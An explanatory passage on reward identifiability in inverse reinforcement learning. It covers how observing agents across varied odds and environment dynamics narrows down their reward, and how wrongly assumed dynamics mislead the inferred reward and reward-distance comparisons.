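Changing the odds can also show an observer which reward an agent has. Suppose a softmax agent has β = 5 and the observer knows that the sure option pays 0.5. At even odds, the agent gambles 56% of the time under either reward. At 90:10, it gambles 89% of the time under R₁ and 18% under R₂. The observer can use the frequencies at the two odds to calculate the gamble's average payment at each, and then solve for its two possible payments.

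An optimal agent reveals less at any given odds, but the point at which it switches is informative. As p rises, the agent starts gambling at p = 4/9 under R₁ and stops at p = 5/9 under R₂.

Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if neither of two data sources determines the other, combining them always leaves less ambiguity than either alone. They suggest combining behavior from several environments, because most sources from a single environment are ambiguous in similar ways. They cite Amin and colleagues (2017) and Cao and colleagues, who both found that data from several tasks reduce the ambiguity.

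*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies experts who maximize the same reward under different dynamics. In its setting, one expert in one environment is never enough to identify the reward. Two experts can identify it up to an added constant if their environments differ enough.

Counting dimensions shows why two environments can be enough to recover a reward on states and actions. With 32 states and 4 actions, such a reward has 127 numbers apart from the constant. A softmax policy in one environment reveals only 96 of them, so at least two environments are necessary.

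To see how much the dynamics must differ, consider a change to the reward that is invisible in both environments. It must equal γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s) for some potential Φ under the first dynamics, and have the same form under the second, possibly with a different potential. In the two-state environment, suppose that under the second dynamics a₁ always leads to s₂ and a₂ to s₁. The two forms must match for all four state-action pairs, which gives four equations. These hold only if each potential has the same value in both states, in which case the change adds a constant to the reward. An observer who sees a softmax agent with a known β act under both dynamics can therefore tell r from r'.

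Identifying a reward that depends on the successor state takes many more environments. With the same numbers of states and actions, an observer has 4,064 numbers to determine apart from shaping. At 96 per environment, the observer needs at least 43 environments, which together must make every transition possible.

According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suitable variation in dynamics is easy to find. Researchers already train simulated robots with different masses and amounts of friction, and a single expert would also be enough if its environment changed over time. The expert must adapt to each change while keeping the same reward. If a commuter hasn't yet noticed that traffic has worsened, they will choose based on the old odds of delay, and an observer who assumes the new odds will wrongly attribute those choices to the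 commuter's reward.

### When the assumed dynamics are wrong

The observer can be mistaken about the odds. Suppose an agent with reward R₁ and β = 5 faces odds of 90:10 and gambles 89% of the time. An observer who assumes even odds correctly infers that the gamble is worth 0.91, but concludes that the payments must add up to 1.82. Payments of 0.1 and 1.72 would fit, but at the true odds they make the gamble worth 0.9·0.1 + 0.1·1.72 ≈ 0.26, so an agent trained on them would take the sure 0.5.

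The learned reward thus explains the demonstrations perfectly under the assumed dynamics but fails in the environment where they took place. The transfer theorem, with the assumed dynamics as τ₁ and the true dynamics as τ₂, shows that this can happen for any state and action whose assumed transition probabilities are wrong.

An observer who infers a reward on states and actions is safer here. The inferred value of 0.91 for gambling is correct whatever odds the observer assumes, because the episode ends immediately. In longer tasks, the formula of Cao and colleagues subtracts γE[v(S')], the discounted expected value of the next state. If v stays the same and the assumed probabilities are off by δ, this term is off by at most γδ times the spread of v over the possible next states, so the error shrinks as the assumed dynamics get more accurate.

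Wrong dynamics can also mislead someone who only wants to compare two rewards. With a fair coin, the STARC distance between the original reward and the one with reversed bets is 0. If the coin lands heads 53% of the time, the correct distance is 1. An agent trained on the reversed bets then always calls tails, which is the worst policy under the original reward. The difference of three percentage points from a fair coin amounts to two standard errors only after about 1,100 tosses.

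Such an error can matter when the possible rewards are far apart. In the coin game, the two possible rewards for each call are 2 apart, so an error of 0.03 in the probability can change the average reward by 0.06. This is more than the bonus of 0.05, so a distance of 0 here depends on knowing the coin's probability more accurately than that. If the rewards for each call were only 0.2 apart, the same error would change the average by 0.006, and the best call would stay the same under both rewards.
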